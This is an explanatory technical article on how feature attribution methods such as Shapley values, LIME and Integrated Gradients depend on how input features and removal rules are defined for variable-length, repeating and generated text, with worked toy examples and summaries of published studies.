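# Defining input features for feature attribution when inputs vary in length and repeat

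## What attribution methods assume about the input

Feature attribution methods explain single predictions of a machine-learning model. A method takes one input and one number that the model outputs for it, such as the probability of a class, and scores each part of the input, called a feature, by how much it contributed to that number. A positive score means that the feature raised the number, and a negative score means that the feature lowered it. Engineers use these scores largely for debugging. For example, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, examined a text classifier that separated posts about Christianity from posts about atheism with 94% accuracy on held-out data. The scores showed that the classifier relied on words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have no connection with either subject.

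### Scores over a fixed list of features

The simplest setting is a table. Suppose a bank has a model that predicts whether an applicant will repay a loan, and each applicant is a row with columns for income, debt and age. Every row has the same columns, and "income" means the same thing in all of them, so whoever designed the table has already decided what the features are.

In the usual notation, the input is a vector x = (x₁, …, x_d) and the model is a function f that maps x to a number. An attribution is a second vector of length d, with one score for each entry of x. *Using Captum to Explain Generative Language Models* (Miglani, Yang et al., 2023) starts from this definition even though its subject is text. Captum is an open-source library of attribution methods.

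Many methods measure a column's contribution by comparing the model's output with and without it. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, 2020) describes 26 existing methods as versions of this idea. They differ in how they remove features, which behaviour of the model they explain, and how they summarize the results into a score per feature. A model trained on three columns cannot take a row with two, so each method needs a removal rule, which specifies what to feed the model in place of an absent feature, for example a fixed baseline value or a value drawn from another row.

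A removal rule turns the model into a value function v over subsets of N, the set of all features. For any subset S, v(S) is the model's output when the features in S keep their real values and the removal rule fills in the rest. So v(N) is the ordinary prediction, and v(∅) is the output when every feature is absent.

The leave-one-out score of feature i is the drop in output when that feature alone goes missing, v(N) − v(N∖{i}). It is cheap and easy to explain, but it handles teamwork badly. Take a loan model with only two columns, income and debt, and these invented values:

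- v(∅) = 0.10
- v({income}) = 0.30
- v({debt}) = 0.20
- v({income, debt}) = 0.70

The leave-one-out score of income is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50, and that of debt is 0.70 − 0.30 = 0.40. The scores add up to 0.90, but the two columns together raised the output by only 0.60. Part of that rise occurs only when both columns are present, and each score includes all of that part.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953 as a way to divide the payoff of a cooperative game, avoids the double counting by averaging over every order in which the features could arrive. If income comes first it adds 0.20 and debt then adds 0.40. If debt comes first it adds 0.10 and income then adds 0.50. The averages are 0.35 for income and 0.25 for debt, which sum to 0.60. For d features the formula is

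φᵢ = Σ over S ⊆ N∖{i} of [ |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The first bracket is the fraction of all d! orders in which exactly the members of the set S come before i. The second is the marginal contribution of i to S.

Shapley values satisfy efficiency, which means that the scores add up to v(N) − v(∅). They also satisfy symmetry, so two features that make the same difference to every set receive the same score, and the null-player property, so a feature that never changes the output scores zero. The formula above is the only one that satisfies these three conditions and a fourth, that the scores for a sum of two value functions are the sums of the scores for each. *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey by Sarpong and Commey (2026), sets out this result. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017) applied it to model explanations under the name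 SHAP.

Shapley values depend on N, the list of features. If the list changes, the same theorem gives a different but equally unique set of scores. The weights also depend on the length of the list, d. Leave-one-out scores depend on the list too. In *On the Robustness of Removal-Based Feature Attributions*, Lin, Covert and Lee (2023) write both kinds of score as weighted sums of the same quantities v(S). For each feature, leave-one-out gives nonzero weight to just two sets, while Shapley values give nonzero weight to all 2^d. Exact Shapley values are rare in practice because computing them involves all 2^d sets. Sarpong and Commey put the limit at about 20 features, beyond which people sample random orders and average.

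### LIME and Integrated Gradients

Ribeiro and colleagues' LIME method approximates a complicated model near one input with a simple one. It represents the input as a row of switches, all on, where each switch stands for something a person can recognise, such as a word in a text or a patch of similar pixels in an image. It then turns off random subsets of the switches, rebuilds an input from each pattern, records the model's output, and fits a linear function to the results, giving more weight to perturbed copies closer to the original. The fitted coefficients are the scores, and a cap K on the number of nonzero coefficients keeps the explanation short.

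The features LIME switches on and off need not match the model's own inputs. A classifier may run on word embeddings (vectors of numbers that stand for words) while LIME switches whole words. This makes LIME usable on text, but someone has to choose the features. The faithfulness test in the same paper barely tests this choice. LIME recovered over 90% of the features that two deliberately simple classifiers relied on, but those classifiers took words as inputs, so the model and the explanation already used the same features.

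Integrated Gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, uses the model's gradient, the rate at which the output changes as one coordinate of the input changes. The user picks a baseline input x′ that stands for the absence of signal, such as a black image, and the method accumulates the gradient along the straight line from x′ to x:

IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′)) / ∂xᵢ dα

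The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), where x′ is the baseline. This property is the counterpart of efficiency. The scores depend heavily on the baseline. For f = x₁x₂ at the input (1, 1), Sarpong and Commey compute scores of (½, ½) from the baseline (0, 0) and (0, 1) from the baseline (1, 0). A feature that equals its baseline value always scores zero. Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues (2023) point out in *Trustworthy Machine Learning* the odd result that the black pixels of a black camera get no credit against a black baseline.

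The axioms do not single out one method for every purpose. For the smaller of two numbers, min(x₁, x₂), at the input (1, 3) with a zero baseline, Integrated Gradients gives all the credit to x₁, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues call the preference between the two "somewhat subjective". *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2023) reports counterexamples to the uniqueness claims that Sundararajan and colleagues made for Integrated Gradients, and gives new characterisations within a stated class of methods.

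On text, each xᵢ in the formula is one number in the embedding of one token (a token is the unit into which the model's tokenizer cuts its input, often a word or part of a word). Miglani and colleagues describe how Captum adds up the scores for these numbers to get one score per token, so the scores have already been grouped before anyone reads the result.

### Three ways the table breaks down

For example, a model might output the probability that a film review is positive. The review "good cast good plot weak end" has six words, five of them distinct, but no columns to use as input features.

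One difficulty is that inputs vary in size. One review may be short and the next two hundred words long, so the two have no common list of features. Engineers often pad texts with filler to a fixed length, say 512 tokens, which formally restores the table, with 512 columns and every row complete. But column 4 now holds "plot" in one row and "the" in another, so the heading "fourth token" is much less informative than "income" was. With molecules, the number of features can grow faster than the number of atoms. Sundararajan and colleagues computed attributions for a chemistry network whose inputs were atoms and pairs of atoms. A molecule of 10 atoms has 45 pairs, and one of 20 atoms has 190.

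Repeated symbols would be a problem even if every review had exactly six words. Two columns of a table can hold the same number without confusion because their headings tell them apart. Text has no headings, so the symbol itself often has to identify the feature. If "good" appears twice in a review, once as the third word, the feature could be "the word good", which covers both appearances, or "the third word", which covers only one. Tokenizers also create repeats that a reader would not notice. The essay *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* splits "Is this the Krusty Krab?" into eight tokens, and " Kr" appears twice, once from "Krusty" and once from "Krab".

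Whether each appearance gets its own score can matter a good deal. On one version of the chemistry network, Sundararajan and colleagues noticed that several atoms in a molecule received identical scores although they were bonded to different neighbours. This led them to a flaw in the architecture, which made atoms of the same type, with the same number of bonds of each kind, contribute identically. They could not have seen this pattern if they had kept only one total per chemical element.

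The last difficulty is that one object may have several encodings. Chemists can write ethanol as the string CCO or as OCC. The first symbol is a carbon atom in one string and the oxygen atom in the other, so the meaning of "the score of the first symbol" depends on which string is used. Ordinary text has a milder form of the problem, because two tokenizers may split the same sentence in different places. Miglani and colleagues mention one that splits "spending" into "_sp" and "ending".

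### Feature spaces for one short review

Even for six words, the features can reasonably be defined in several ways. The right-hand column gives the number of cases in which a method might have to evaluate v.

| Feature space | Features of "good cast good plot weak end" | Number of features | Possible sets S |
|---|---|---|---|
| Characters | 23 letters and 5 spaces | 28 | 268,435,456 |
| Tokens | whatever the tokenizer produces | 6 if each word is one token | 64 in that case |
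| Occurrences | first "good", "cast", second "good", "plot", "weak", "end" | 6 | 64 |
| Distinct words | "good", "cast", "plot", "weak", "end" | 5 | 32 |
| Phrases | "good cast", "good plot", "weak end" | 3 | 8 |
| Unordered collection | two copies of "good", one each of the others, no positions | 6, two of them interchangeable | 48 |

The 48 in the last row is 3 × 2⁴, which comes from keeping zero, one or two copies of "good" and independently keeping or dropping each of the four other words. Occurrences and the unordered collection both have six elements, but the collection has no positions, so sets that differ only in which "good" is missing are the same.

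These lists also differ in what they can express. An explanation over an unordered collection of words cannot show that the model responds to their order. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". No explanation based on the presence or absence of image patches can account for that label, because every patch is sepia. An attribution method still returns scores when the feature space is poor, and those scores look no different from good ones.

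Tokens are the obvious default features for a language model because they are its input, but the model's design does not determine the choice. A user who wants to know whether the praise for the cast mattered is asking about a phrase. Captum lets users define features as tokens, words, phrases or whole sentences. Sarpong and Commey ask researchers to state what they counted as a feature whenever they publish attributions, and they consider the right unit for large language models an open problem.

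### Comparing scores across inputs

When inputs have no shared list of features, many methods build a new list for each input. LIME creates its on/off features from the text being explained, and a Shapley calculation over tokens treats the tokens of one prompt as its players. This works for a single prediction but causes problems when someone wants to compare explanations of different inputs.

In the loan table, the average size of the income score over ten thousand applicants is a sensible measure of how much the model relies on income. Reviews have no such column to average. Ribeiro and colleagues faced this problem when choosing a few representative explanations to show a user. Their procedure arranges the scores in a matrix W with one row per input and one column per feature, computes the overall importance of column j as the square root of Σᵢ |Wᵢⱼ|, and picks inputs that together cover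 the important columns.

"Why Should I Trust You?" (Ribeiro et al., 2016) selects which examples to show people by using a table of feature importances, with a row for each input and a column for each feature. For text, each word is a column. The paper leaves the equivalent for images to future work, since a patch in one photograph has no natural counterpart in the next. This gap matters in practice because the selection method helped people clean up a text classifier. Those who saw the selected examples marked an average of 200 words for removal, against 157 for those who saw random examples, and the resulting classifiers generalised better.

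Matching by word is a compromise because it puts the "good" in "good cast" and the "good" in "no good" in the same column, even though the model may treat them quite differently. Matching by position is usually worse, for the same reason that padding is.

Scores for a feature with the same name can be on different scales in different inputs. Suppose the model gives probability 0.9 to both a six-word review and a two-hundred-word review, and 0.5 to either when every word is absent. By the efficiency property, the Shapley values sum to 0.4 in each review. The average per occurrence is about 0.067 in the short review and 0.002 in the long one, so a score of 0.02 for "good" would be less than a third of the average in the first and ten times the average in the second. Averaging raw scores over reviews of different lengths therefore gives short texts more weight. Dividing each score by its text's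 total would not correct this, because the totals here are equal.

Some of the theory also assumes that features match across inputs. Lin and colleagues prove bounds on how much attributions can change when the input changes slightly, measuring the change as the distance between two score vectors. If one word is added to the review and each occurrence is a feature, the vectors have six and seven entries, so they can't be subtracted until someone decides which entries correspond. Features also need to be comparable when two methods are compared. Sarpong and Commey advise checking that both methods explained the same output and divided the input into features of the same size before treating a disagreement between them as real.

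## Removing an element when the length can change

A removal rule for tables can only replace one value with another, but text classifiers accept inputs of many lengths. A classifier that scores a six-word review can also score the five words that remain after one is deleted. An attribution method for sequences can therefore either delete an element or replace it to keep the length the same, and the attribution scores depend on which it does.

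The difference is easy to calculate for a toy model that returns the share of words in a review that equal "good". For "good cast good plot weak end", it returns 2/6.

### Five removal rules

Deletion is the most literal removal rule. Without "end", the model receives "good cast good plot weak" and returns 2/5, so the leave-one-out score of "end" is 2/6 − 2/5 = −1/15. Without one "good", it returns 1/5, so that "good" scores 2/6 − 1/5 = 2/15. Deleting a word also moves every later word up one place. The toy model ignores positions, but language models generally use them. Deleting one word often leaves text that somebody might have written, while deleting most of a long review leaves fragments. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) gives two reasons to avoid deletion: it changes token positions and requires tokenizing the shortened text again.

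The usual alternative is to replace the word with a mask token, a placeholder symbol, so that the model still receives six items. Masking "end" leaves the output at 2/6, so "end" scores 0. Masking one "good" lowers the output to 1/6, so that occurrence scores 1/6. A padding token can be used instead. Some models are trained to fill in masked tokens, including the diffusion language model in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026), so masked text resembles their training inputs. Autoregressive models, which predict each token from the ones before it, have no placeholder that they were trained to treat as missing information.

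A baseline embedding replaces the vector that represents a token. It can be all zeros, the average of all embeddings, or the embedding of a mask or padding token. *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers* (2025) lists all four as baselines for Integrated Gradients on text. It leaves the markers at the start and end of the text unchanged in the baseline so that they score zero. Replacing the vector keeps the length and positions the same, and in the toy model it gives the same scores as a mask. However, a vector of zeros is not the embedding of any ordinary word. Integrated Gradients also evaluates the model on blends of the baseline and the real embedding, which may not match any token even when the baseline does.

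Blocking attention leaves the token in the sequence but stops the model from using it. In a transformer, the architecture behind most language models, each position takes a weighted average of information from other positions, with weights that add up to 1. Blocking sets the removed token's weight to zero. The toy model is equivalent to an attention layer that gives each of the six words a weight of 1/6. If the software excludes "end" before it normalises the weights, as is usual, the other five words get 1/5 each and the output is 2/5, the same as with deletion. If it sets the weight to zero after normalising, the other weights stay at 1/6 and the output is the same as with masking. "We masked the attention" can therefore describe two procedures that give different scores, even though neither changes the position of any word.

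The last rule puts a sampled word in the gap. Lin and colleagues write this as an average:

v(S) = E over x′ drawn from q of f(x_S, x′)

Here x_S holds the features that stay, and q is the distribution that supplies the missing ones. A fixed baseline is the special case in which q always returns the same value. Marginal sampling draws the missing features from the data regardless of x_S, while conditional sampling draws them from their distribution given x_S.

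Suppose one word in ten across all reviews is "good". Under marginal sampling, replacing "end" gives an expected output of 2.1/6, so "end" scores −1/60. Replacing one "good" gives 1.1/6, so that occurrence scores 3/20. A conditional sampler, which draws words based on the rest of the review, might draw "good" for the first slot 40% of the time. The first "good" would then score only 0.6/6, or 1/10, because the sampler more often replaces it with the same word.

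| Removal rule | Length | Later positions | Resembles real inputs? | Score of "end" | Score of one "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 5 | move up one | often, if little is missing | −1/15 | 2/15 |
| Mask or padding token | 6 | unchanged | if the model trained on such gaps | 0 | 1/6 |
| Baseline embedding | 6 | unchanged | rarely | 0 | 1/6 |
| Blocked attention, weights renormalised | 6, of which the model reads 5 | unchanged | if the model trained on such gaps | −1/15 | 2/15 |
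| Marginal sampling | 6 | unchanged | each word does, the sentence may not | −1/60 | 3/20 |

### Credit for length

Deleting a word combines two changes, blanking the word and closing the gap. For "end", blanking leaves the output at 2/6 and closing the gap raises it to 2/5, so the score of −1/15 comes entirely from the change in length. For one "good", blanking lowers the output from 2/6 to 1/6 and closing the gap raises it to 1/5, so the score is 1/6 − 1/30 = 2/15.

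A word's deletion score therefore also includes its effect on length. Every word in the review makes the text longer and so dilutes the other words. Under deletion, the two "good"s score 2/15 each and the other four words score −1/15 each, for a total of zero. Under masking, the scores add up to 1/3, the model's full output.

Neither answer is wrong. If the reviewer had stopped after "weak", the output would have been 2/5, as deletion correctly shows. But the −1/15 doesn't mean that the model treats "end" as a negative word. With a real classifier, nobody can separate the two effects by hand, so it helps to compute both scores and compare them.

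Deletion causes another problem for Shapley values, which require v(∅), the output when every word is removed. The toy model returns 0/6 when all the words are masked, but if they are deleted, the share of "good" is 0/0, so someone has to choose a value c. Each word comes first in one sixth of all orders, and its marginal contribution is then measured from c, so raising c from 0 lowers every word's score by c/6. With c = 0, each "good" scores 0.36 and each other word about −0.097. With c = 1/3, the scores are about 0.304 and −0.152. The ranking stays the same, but a small positive score could become negative.

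An empty string is a valid prompt for a large language model, so the model's behaviour on it is a natural reference point. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025) use this reference point in *llmSHAP*.

### The Element Shapley Value for video frames

*Play Fair* (Price and Damen, 2020) presents an early and unusually complete version of Shapley values with deletion. It scores each frame for models that classify the action in a video. Price and Damen delete frames instead of replacing them with stand-ins because the choice of stand-in strongly affects the scores, and because duplicated frames can make video models behave oddly.

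Price and Damen's method, the Element Shapley Value, treats frames as players and drops the absent ones, keeping the rest in order. To find what frame 2 adds to frames 1 and 4, for example, it compares the model's output on the clip (1, 2, 4) with its output on (1, 4). The Shapley formula then averages such differences over all subsequences. For the empty clip, Price and Damen use the share of training videos in each class, which is a reasonable guess when there are no frames to go on. With 174 classes this share averages about 0.6%, so for most classes it has little effect on the scores.

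This approach needs a model that accepts clips of any length. One of their two models, the Temporal Segment Network (TSN), already did. For the other, the Temporal Relation Network (TRN), they trained eight small networks on top of the same frame features, one for each clip length from 1 to 8. They first tried training the eight together, but the individual networks then performed very poorly on their own, so they trained them separately. The combined model gives each length equal weight:

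f_ms(X) = average over s = 1, …, min(n, 8) of the average of fˢ(X′) over all subsequences X′ of X with s frames

Here n is the number of frames in the clip X, and fˢ is the network for clips of length s. For a three-frame clip, the output is the average of three numbers: the one-frame network's average output over the three single frames, the two-frame network's average output over the three ordered pairs, and the three-frame network's output on the whole clip.

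The combined model was built for short clips, so it avoids artificial frames, but frames still get credit for clip length. Suppose each of the eight networks ignored its frames and returned a fixed number, and these numbers rose with clip length. A longer clip would then score higher whatever it showed. By symmetry and efficiency, all frames would share that increase equally, so each would get a positive attribution without contributing any visual evidence.

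A clip of n frames has 2ⁿ subsequences, so Price and Damen also give a sampling algorithm:

1. Start with every single-frame clip.
2. Extend each clip by every frame that it lacks, and keep at most m of the results at random.
3. Repeat until the clips reach full length. The output for a longer clip reuses the outputs already computed for the shorter clips inside it.
4. For each frame and each length, subtract the average output of clips without the frame from the average output of clips that are one frame longer and include it.
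5. Average these differences over all lengths, and repeat the whole procedure to reduce the error.

On 16-frame videos with m = 256 and four repetitions, the algorithm sampled fewer than 19% of the subsequences, and its scores correlated at 0.99 with the exact scores. For a 49-frame video, it cut the number of model evaluations from about 10¹⁴ to 49,000.

Price and Damen compared their scores with those from Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM, a gradient-based method popular for images. They used the validation set of Something-Something v2, a collection of short clips with labels such as "Plugging [...] into [...]". The baseline for Integrated Gradients was the average frame.

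| Correlation between scores | TRN | TSN |
|---|---|---|
| Element Shapley Value and Integrated Gradients | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| Element Shapley Value and Grad-CAM | 0.56 | 0.89 |
| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM | 0.81 | 0.82 |

They also measured TRN's accuracy after discarding frames from eight-frame clips. Dropping the four frames with the lowest scores raised accuracy by 20% with the Element Shapley Value, 8% with Grad-CAM and 7% with Integrated Gradients. Accuracy can rise in this test because the scores were computed for the correct class, as Price and Damen acknowledge. The test also favours their method, which measures contributions by dropping frames, whereas Integrated Gradients measures them against an average frame. Still, it shows that frames can do harm, since on average four of the eight lowered the score of the correct class. TRN kept its accuracy with only two frames left.

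Price and Damen state two limitations. The frame scores are uninformative when the model's output for a class is very small. Their implementation also scores each frame independently, without taking advantage of similar features across frames. Neighbouring video frames usually look alike, so the second limitation applies to many clips.

### How much the removal rule matters for language models

The most direct recent measurements come from *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026), which tests explanations based on attention and gradient scores from seven language models with 1.5 to 8 billion parameters. Basu and Chakraborty kept the top-scoring 20% of tokens, removed the rest, and checked how much of the prediction survived. They repeated this with 50 random sets of tokens of the same size and calculated the win rate, which is the share of random sets that the top-scoring tokens beat. They compared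 two ways of removing tokens: deleting them, and replacing them with tokens sampled from other texts in the same dataset.

In their worked example, the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie", the explanation picks out "gorgeous" and "seductive". This same explanation beats 92% of the random sets when words are deleted, but only 68% when they are replaced with sampled words.

The largest gap came from Llama 3.2 on e-SNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another. Attention scores had a win rate of 86.4% under deletion but only 42.6% with sampled words, which is worse than chance. On long film reviews, the win rate was usually higher with sampled words. For Llama 3.2 it was 91.8%, compared with 71.3% under deletion, probably because deleting 80% of a long review leaves very damaged text.

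These are the extremes, however. On short texts, deletion gave the higher win rate in 67% of cases, with a median gap of only 1.7 percentage points. In five of the 28 combinations of model and dataset for attention scores, switching rules moved the win rate across 55%, the threshold Basu and Chakraborty use for positive evidence. The choice of rule often makes little difference, but nobody can predict when it will matter.

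Mask tokens did much worse than deletion. In a smaller test on 100 short film-review sentences with GPT-2, an autoregressive model, the win rate of attention scores was 59.8% under deletion, 12.9% with an "unknown word" token and 13.4% with a padding token. The win rate of gradient scores fell from 52.8% to about 22%. This conflicts with *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026), which masks words in prompts on the grounds that a mask token removes a word's meaning without making the input unnatural. GPT-2 is old and small, so the result may not hold for every model, but it is a good reason to test a mask token before relying on it.

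Attribution methods can rank the same when one filler is swapped for another. *Jacobian Scopes* (2026) introduces a family of attribution methods and compares them with existing ones by replacing the top-ranked tokens and measuring the effect on the model. The main test replaced the tokens' embeddings with zeros, and a repeat used the embedding of a padding token. On the LLaMA and Qwen models, the new methods kept their ranking against the older ones. Both fillers preserve length and positions, so the result is little evidence of what would have happened if the tokens had been deleted.

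*Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test* (2022) reports the mean over deletion, blocked attention and a mask token. This hides the disagreement between them, which a reader needs to know about. A better approach, recommended by Basu and Chakraborty, is to report at least two rules separately and treat a gap between their results as uncertainty about the explanation.

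### Inputs unlike the training data

The main objection to all removal rules is that they test the model on inputs it never learned to handle. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021) illustrate this in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* with a classifier that learns the sentiment of single words. To explain a prediction, the method replaces the word with a mask token and compares the outputs. But the mask token never appeared in the training data for this task, so the model's output for it comes largely from the random starting weights and other training settings. Every explanation depends on that output.

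Hase and colleagues find an older form of the objection unconvincing. It holds that when a score falls, nobody can tell whether the model lost information or just reacted badly to a strange input. They argue that for a given trained model the cause is clear, because replacing the features changed the output. They object instead that explanations partly reflect accidents of training, while readers expect them to reflect what the model learned from data.

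In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) describe an image classifier that correctly finds a tumour in a brain scan but switches to "healthy" when they black out parts of the scan away from the tumour. This problem is known as missingness bias, and they measure it by how far the frequencies of the predicted classes shift between complete and partly blanked inputs. The bias depends strongly on how much is missing. This matters more for Shapley values than for leave-one-out scores, because Shapley values give nearly empty inputs as much total weight as nearly complete ones.

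Developers could also exploit unrealistic inputs to hide a model's use of a sensitive feature. Lin and colleagues analyse two models that agree on all realistic inputs but differ on others. If a removal rule produces unrealistic inputs, the two models can receive very different scores. With exact conditional sampling, the filled-in inputs are always realistic, so the scores must match. However, conditional distributions are harder to estimate accurately.

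One approach is to train the model on partial inputs. Hase and colleagues added a second copy of every training example, with the same label but only 5% to 50% of its tokens. This lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average across six text datasets and made the models much more robust to missing tokens. They also compared five removal rules and found that some produced stranger inputs than others, but changing the training helped much more than changing the rule.

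Retraining can't help explain a model already in service, because it produces a different model. Sridhar and colleagues propose a fix that takes less computation and leaves the original model unchanged. They fit a small linear correction to the model's outputs, which moves its answer on a partly blanked input towards its answer on the complete one. In tests on medical exam questions with Llama-3.1-8B, and on images and tables, the correction often reduced the bias more than retraining did. Strictly speaking, though, the resulting scores explain the corrected model. The study's measure of bias would also miss errors that cancel out, because it compares only overall class frequencies.

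Replacing an element with a sampled substitute requires no change to the model. ReAGent, a method that *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) uses for comparison, replaces each token with plausible alternatives and records the effect on the model's next token. A substitute may carry some of the information it was supposed to remove. Basu and Chakraborty therefore block words that reveal the label, but their list contained no topic words for news articles. They checked 490 examples and found leftover label words in 3.7%, with no significant effect on the win rate.

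How similar the substitute should be to the original depends on the question being asked. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar, 2025) replaces each token with its nearest neighbours in embedding space and compares many sampled answers before and after. In one example, a model's legal advice is sensitive to a person's name, which should be irrelevant. Close substitutes suit this kind of audit, but they are less suitable for measuring how much a word contributed. If the nearest neighbour of "good" is "great", a sentiment model may give almost the same answer for both, and "good" will score close to zero even if the prediction depends heavily on it.

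## Which tokens count as input when a model generates text

A film review is complete before a classifier reads it, so its list of words is settled. A language model that writes text predicts one token, appends it to the text, and reads the longer text to predict the next. The probability of an answer y₁, …, y_T to a prompt x is therefore a product:

p(y₁, …, y_T | x) = p(y₁ | x) × p(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × p(y_T | x, y₁, …, y_{T−1})

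Each generated token is the output of one step and an input to every later step. If the prompt has 20 tokens, the first token of the answer has 20 candidate features and the hundredth has 119.

*Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation* (2020) divides the credit for each predicted word between the source sentence and the part of the translation already written, with shares that add up to 1. The source's share fell as the translation grew.

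### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst specifies five things, whose initials spell SCOPE:

- the score being explained, such as a token's probability or its logit (the raw number that the model converts into a probability)
- the conditioning, meaning what the analyst holds fixed
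- the output being explained, such as one token or a whole answer
- the process by which the model generates text
- the eligible features, meaning those that can receive a score.

The model reads a fixed token, but the attribution method never removes or alters it. In a Shapley calculation, every set of tokens includes it. In Integrated Gradients, it keeps its real embedding along the whole path from the baseline.

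Nguyen's example is a model that receives the prompt *Translate to French: "The dog is black."* and writes "Le chien est noir." There are three settings for models that write token by token:

| Setting | Score explained | Held fixed | Eligible features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | log-probability of "noir", given the prompt and "Le chien est" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
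| Prompt-conditioned | the same | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Whole span | sum of the log-probabilities of all the answer's tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it | the whole answer | the prompt |

Integrated Gradients attributes "noir" mostly to "Le chien est" in the local setting, since those words narrow down what can follow, and mostly to "black" in the prompt-conditioned setting. Both results are correct, since the two settings count different tokens as input.

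Holding the generated words fixed can also change how the prompt's own words compare. Take just three features, "French", "black" and the generated words "Le chien est", and these invented probabilities of "noir":

- 0.9 if "black" and the generated words are present
- 0.3 if the generated words are present without "black"
- 0.3 if "French" and "black" are present without the generated words
- 0 otherwise.

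In the local setting, the Shapley values are 0.50 for the generated words, 0.35 for "black" and 0.05 for "French". With the generated words fixed, "black" scores 0.60 and "French" scores zero, because "Le chien est" already determines the language. The scores now sum to 0.60 instead of 0.90 because they measure only what the prompt adds given those words.

How a model generates text affects which features are eligible for attribution, and some models don't write from left to right. A masked diffusion model starts with blanks and fills them in over several stages, in no fixed order. If it completes "The capital of France is" with "Paris", an analyst might ask which prompt words mattered, or which stage determined that answer. For the second question, the features are the stages, so the analyst can't answer it by removing words.

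### Credit for the model's own words

Nguyen tested the effect of eligibility on OLMoE-1B-7B, a mixture-of-experts model, in which a router sends each token through a few of many sub-networks. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions Open, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen then computed Integrated Gradients scores for the logits of the generated tokens, using all-zero embeddings as the baseline.

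In the local setting, the model's own earlier tokens received 29% of the total attribution (counting negative scores by their absolute value), and the question received 25%. The system prompt, which holds general instructions, received 10%. The remaining 36% went to the chat template, the formatting tokens that mark where each message begins and ends. Much of that share fell on the marker at the start of the text, which tends to attract attention in transformers although it carries no content. Without the template, the generated tokens would account for 45% of the remaining attribution and the question for 39%.

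Nguyen then held the generated tokens fixed and scored only the prompt. The new ranking of prompt tokens had a Spearman correlation of 0.63 with the old one (1 would mean an identical order), and the two top-five lists shared fewer than three tokens on average. Explaining the log-probability instead of the logit changed the ranking about as much, with a correlation of 0.57. So computing local scores and then hiding those of the generated tokens is not a substitute for scoring only the prompt.

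The 29% is specific to short answers from one model and one attribution method. Integrated Gradients scores should also add up to the change in output, but in a test on 60 questions with 200 steps along the path, the median gap was 47% of that change. Much of the gap arose because the router switched between sub-networks along the path, and holding the routing fixed cut it to 17%. The rankings were still informative. For 91% of the generated tokens, removing tokens in order of their score lowered the output faster than removing them in random order.

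Nguyen uses "self-attribution fallacy" for the mistake of reading local scores as a measure of how much the prompt mattered. Suppose a model summarises a document and includes a false claim. An engineer computes local scores for a token in that claim and finds most of the credit on the preceding words of the summary. This shows only that those words helped to predict the token, as they do in most fluent text, and the document may still have contributed to the error. To find out which part of the document contributed, the engineer should hold the summary up to that token fixed and score only the document. The choice affects the repair, since the first result points to how the model generates text and the second to a passage in the source.

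Tests of attribution methods need the same care. Nguyen's rule is to alter only the eligible features and measure the change in the score being explained, using the original answer. In *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026) introduce a method that scores every token before a chosen target. On one of their benchmarks, which has 2,000 passages with questions, they compute scores for the first token of each answer. The model has generated nothing before that token, so the local and prompt-conditioned settings are the same, and the benchmark can't show how a method divides credit between a prompt and a long answer.

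### Influence that passes through generated text

Scoring only the prompt can miss influence that passes through earlier generated tokens. In the translation example, "French" scored zero once "Le chien est" was fixed, but the model wrote "Le chien est" because of the word "French" in the prompt. Walker and Ewetz (2025), in *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs*, argue that most existing methods miss this kind of influence. For each generated token, these methods score the prompt and the earlier generated tokens, discard the scores of the generated tokens, and add the prompt scores to a running total. They call this row attribution.

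The loss is greatest when a model reasons in steps. Suppose that in a prompt, Ann has three boxes of four apples and then gives two apples away. The model writes "3 × 4 = 12" and then "12 − 2 = 10". It can take the 12 in the second line from its own text, so the part of the prompt about the boxes may have little direct effect on the answer.

Walker and Ewetz's method, CAGE, follows this influence back to the prompt:

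1. Use any attribution method to score all the earlier text for each generated token or sentence.
2. Set negative scores to zero and divide the rest by their total, so that each generated item has incoming weights that sum to 1.
3. Trace every path from the output back to the prompt, multiply the weights along each path, and add up the products.

For example, suppose the first line of Ann's sum draws 0.9 of its weight from the sentence about boxes and 0.1 from the sentence about giving apples away. The second line draws 0.6 from the first line, 0.1 from the boxes sentence and 0.3 from the giving-away sentence. Row attribution keeps only the direct weights, 0.1 for the boxes sentence and 0.3 for the giving-away sentence. CAGE also adds the weight that passes through the first line, which gives the boxes sentence 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.64 and the giving-away sentence 0.3 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.36, reversing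 the ranking.

If A is the matrix of direct weights, with a row for each item and a column for each earlier item it draws on, the total influence along all paths is

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)⁻¹

where I is the identity matrix. A² covers paths with one intermediate item, A³ covers paths with two, and so on. The sum ends because influence runs only from earlier text to later text.

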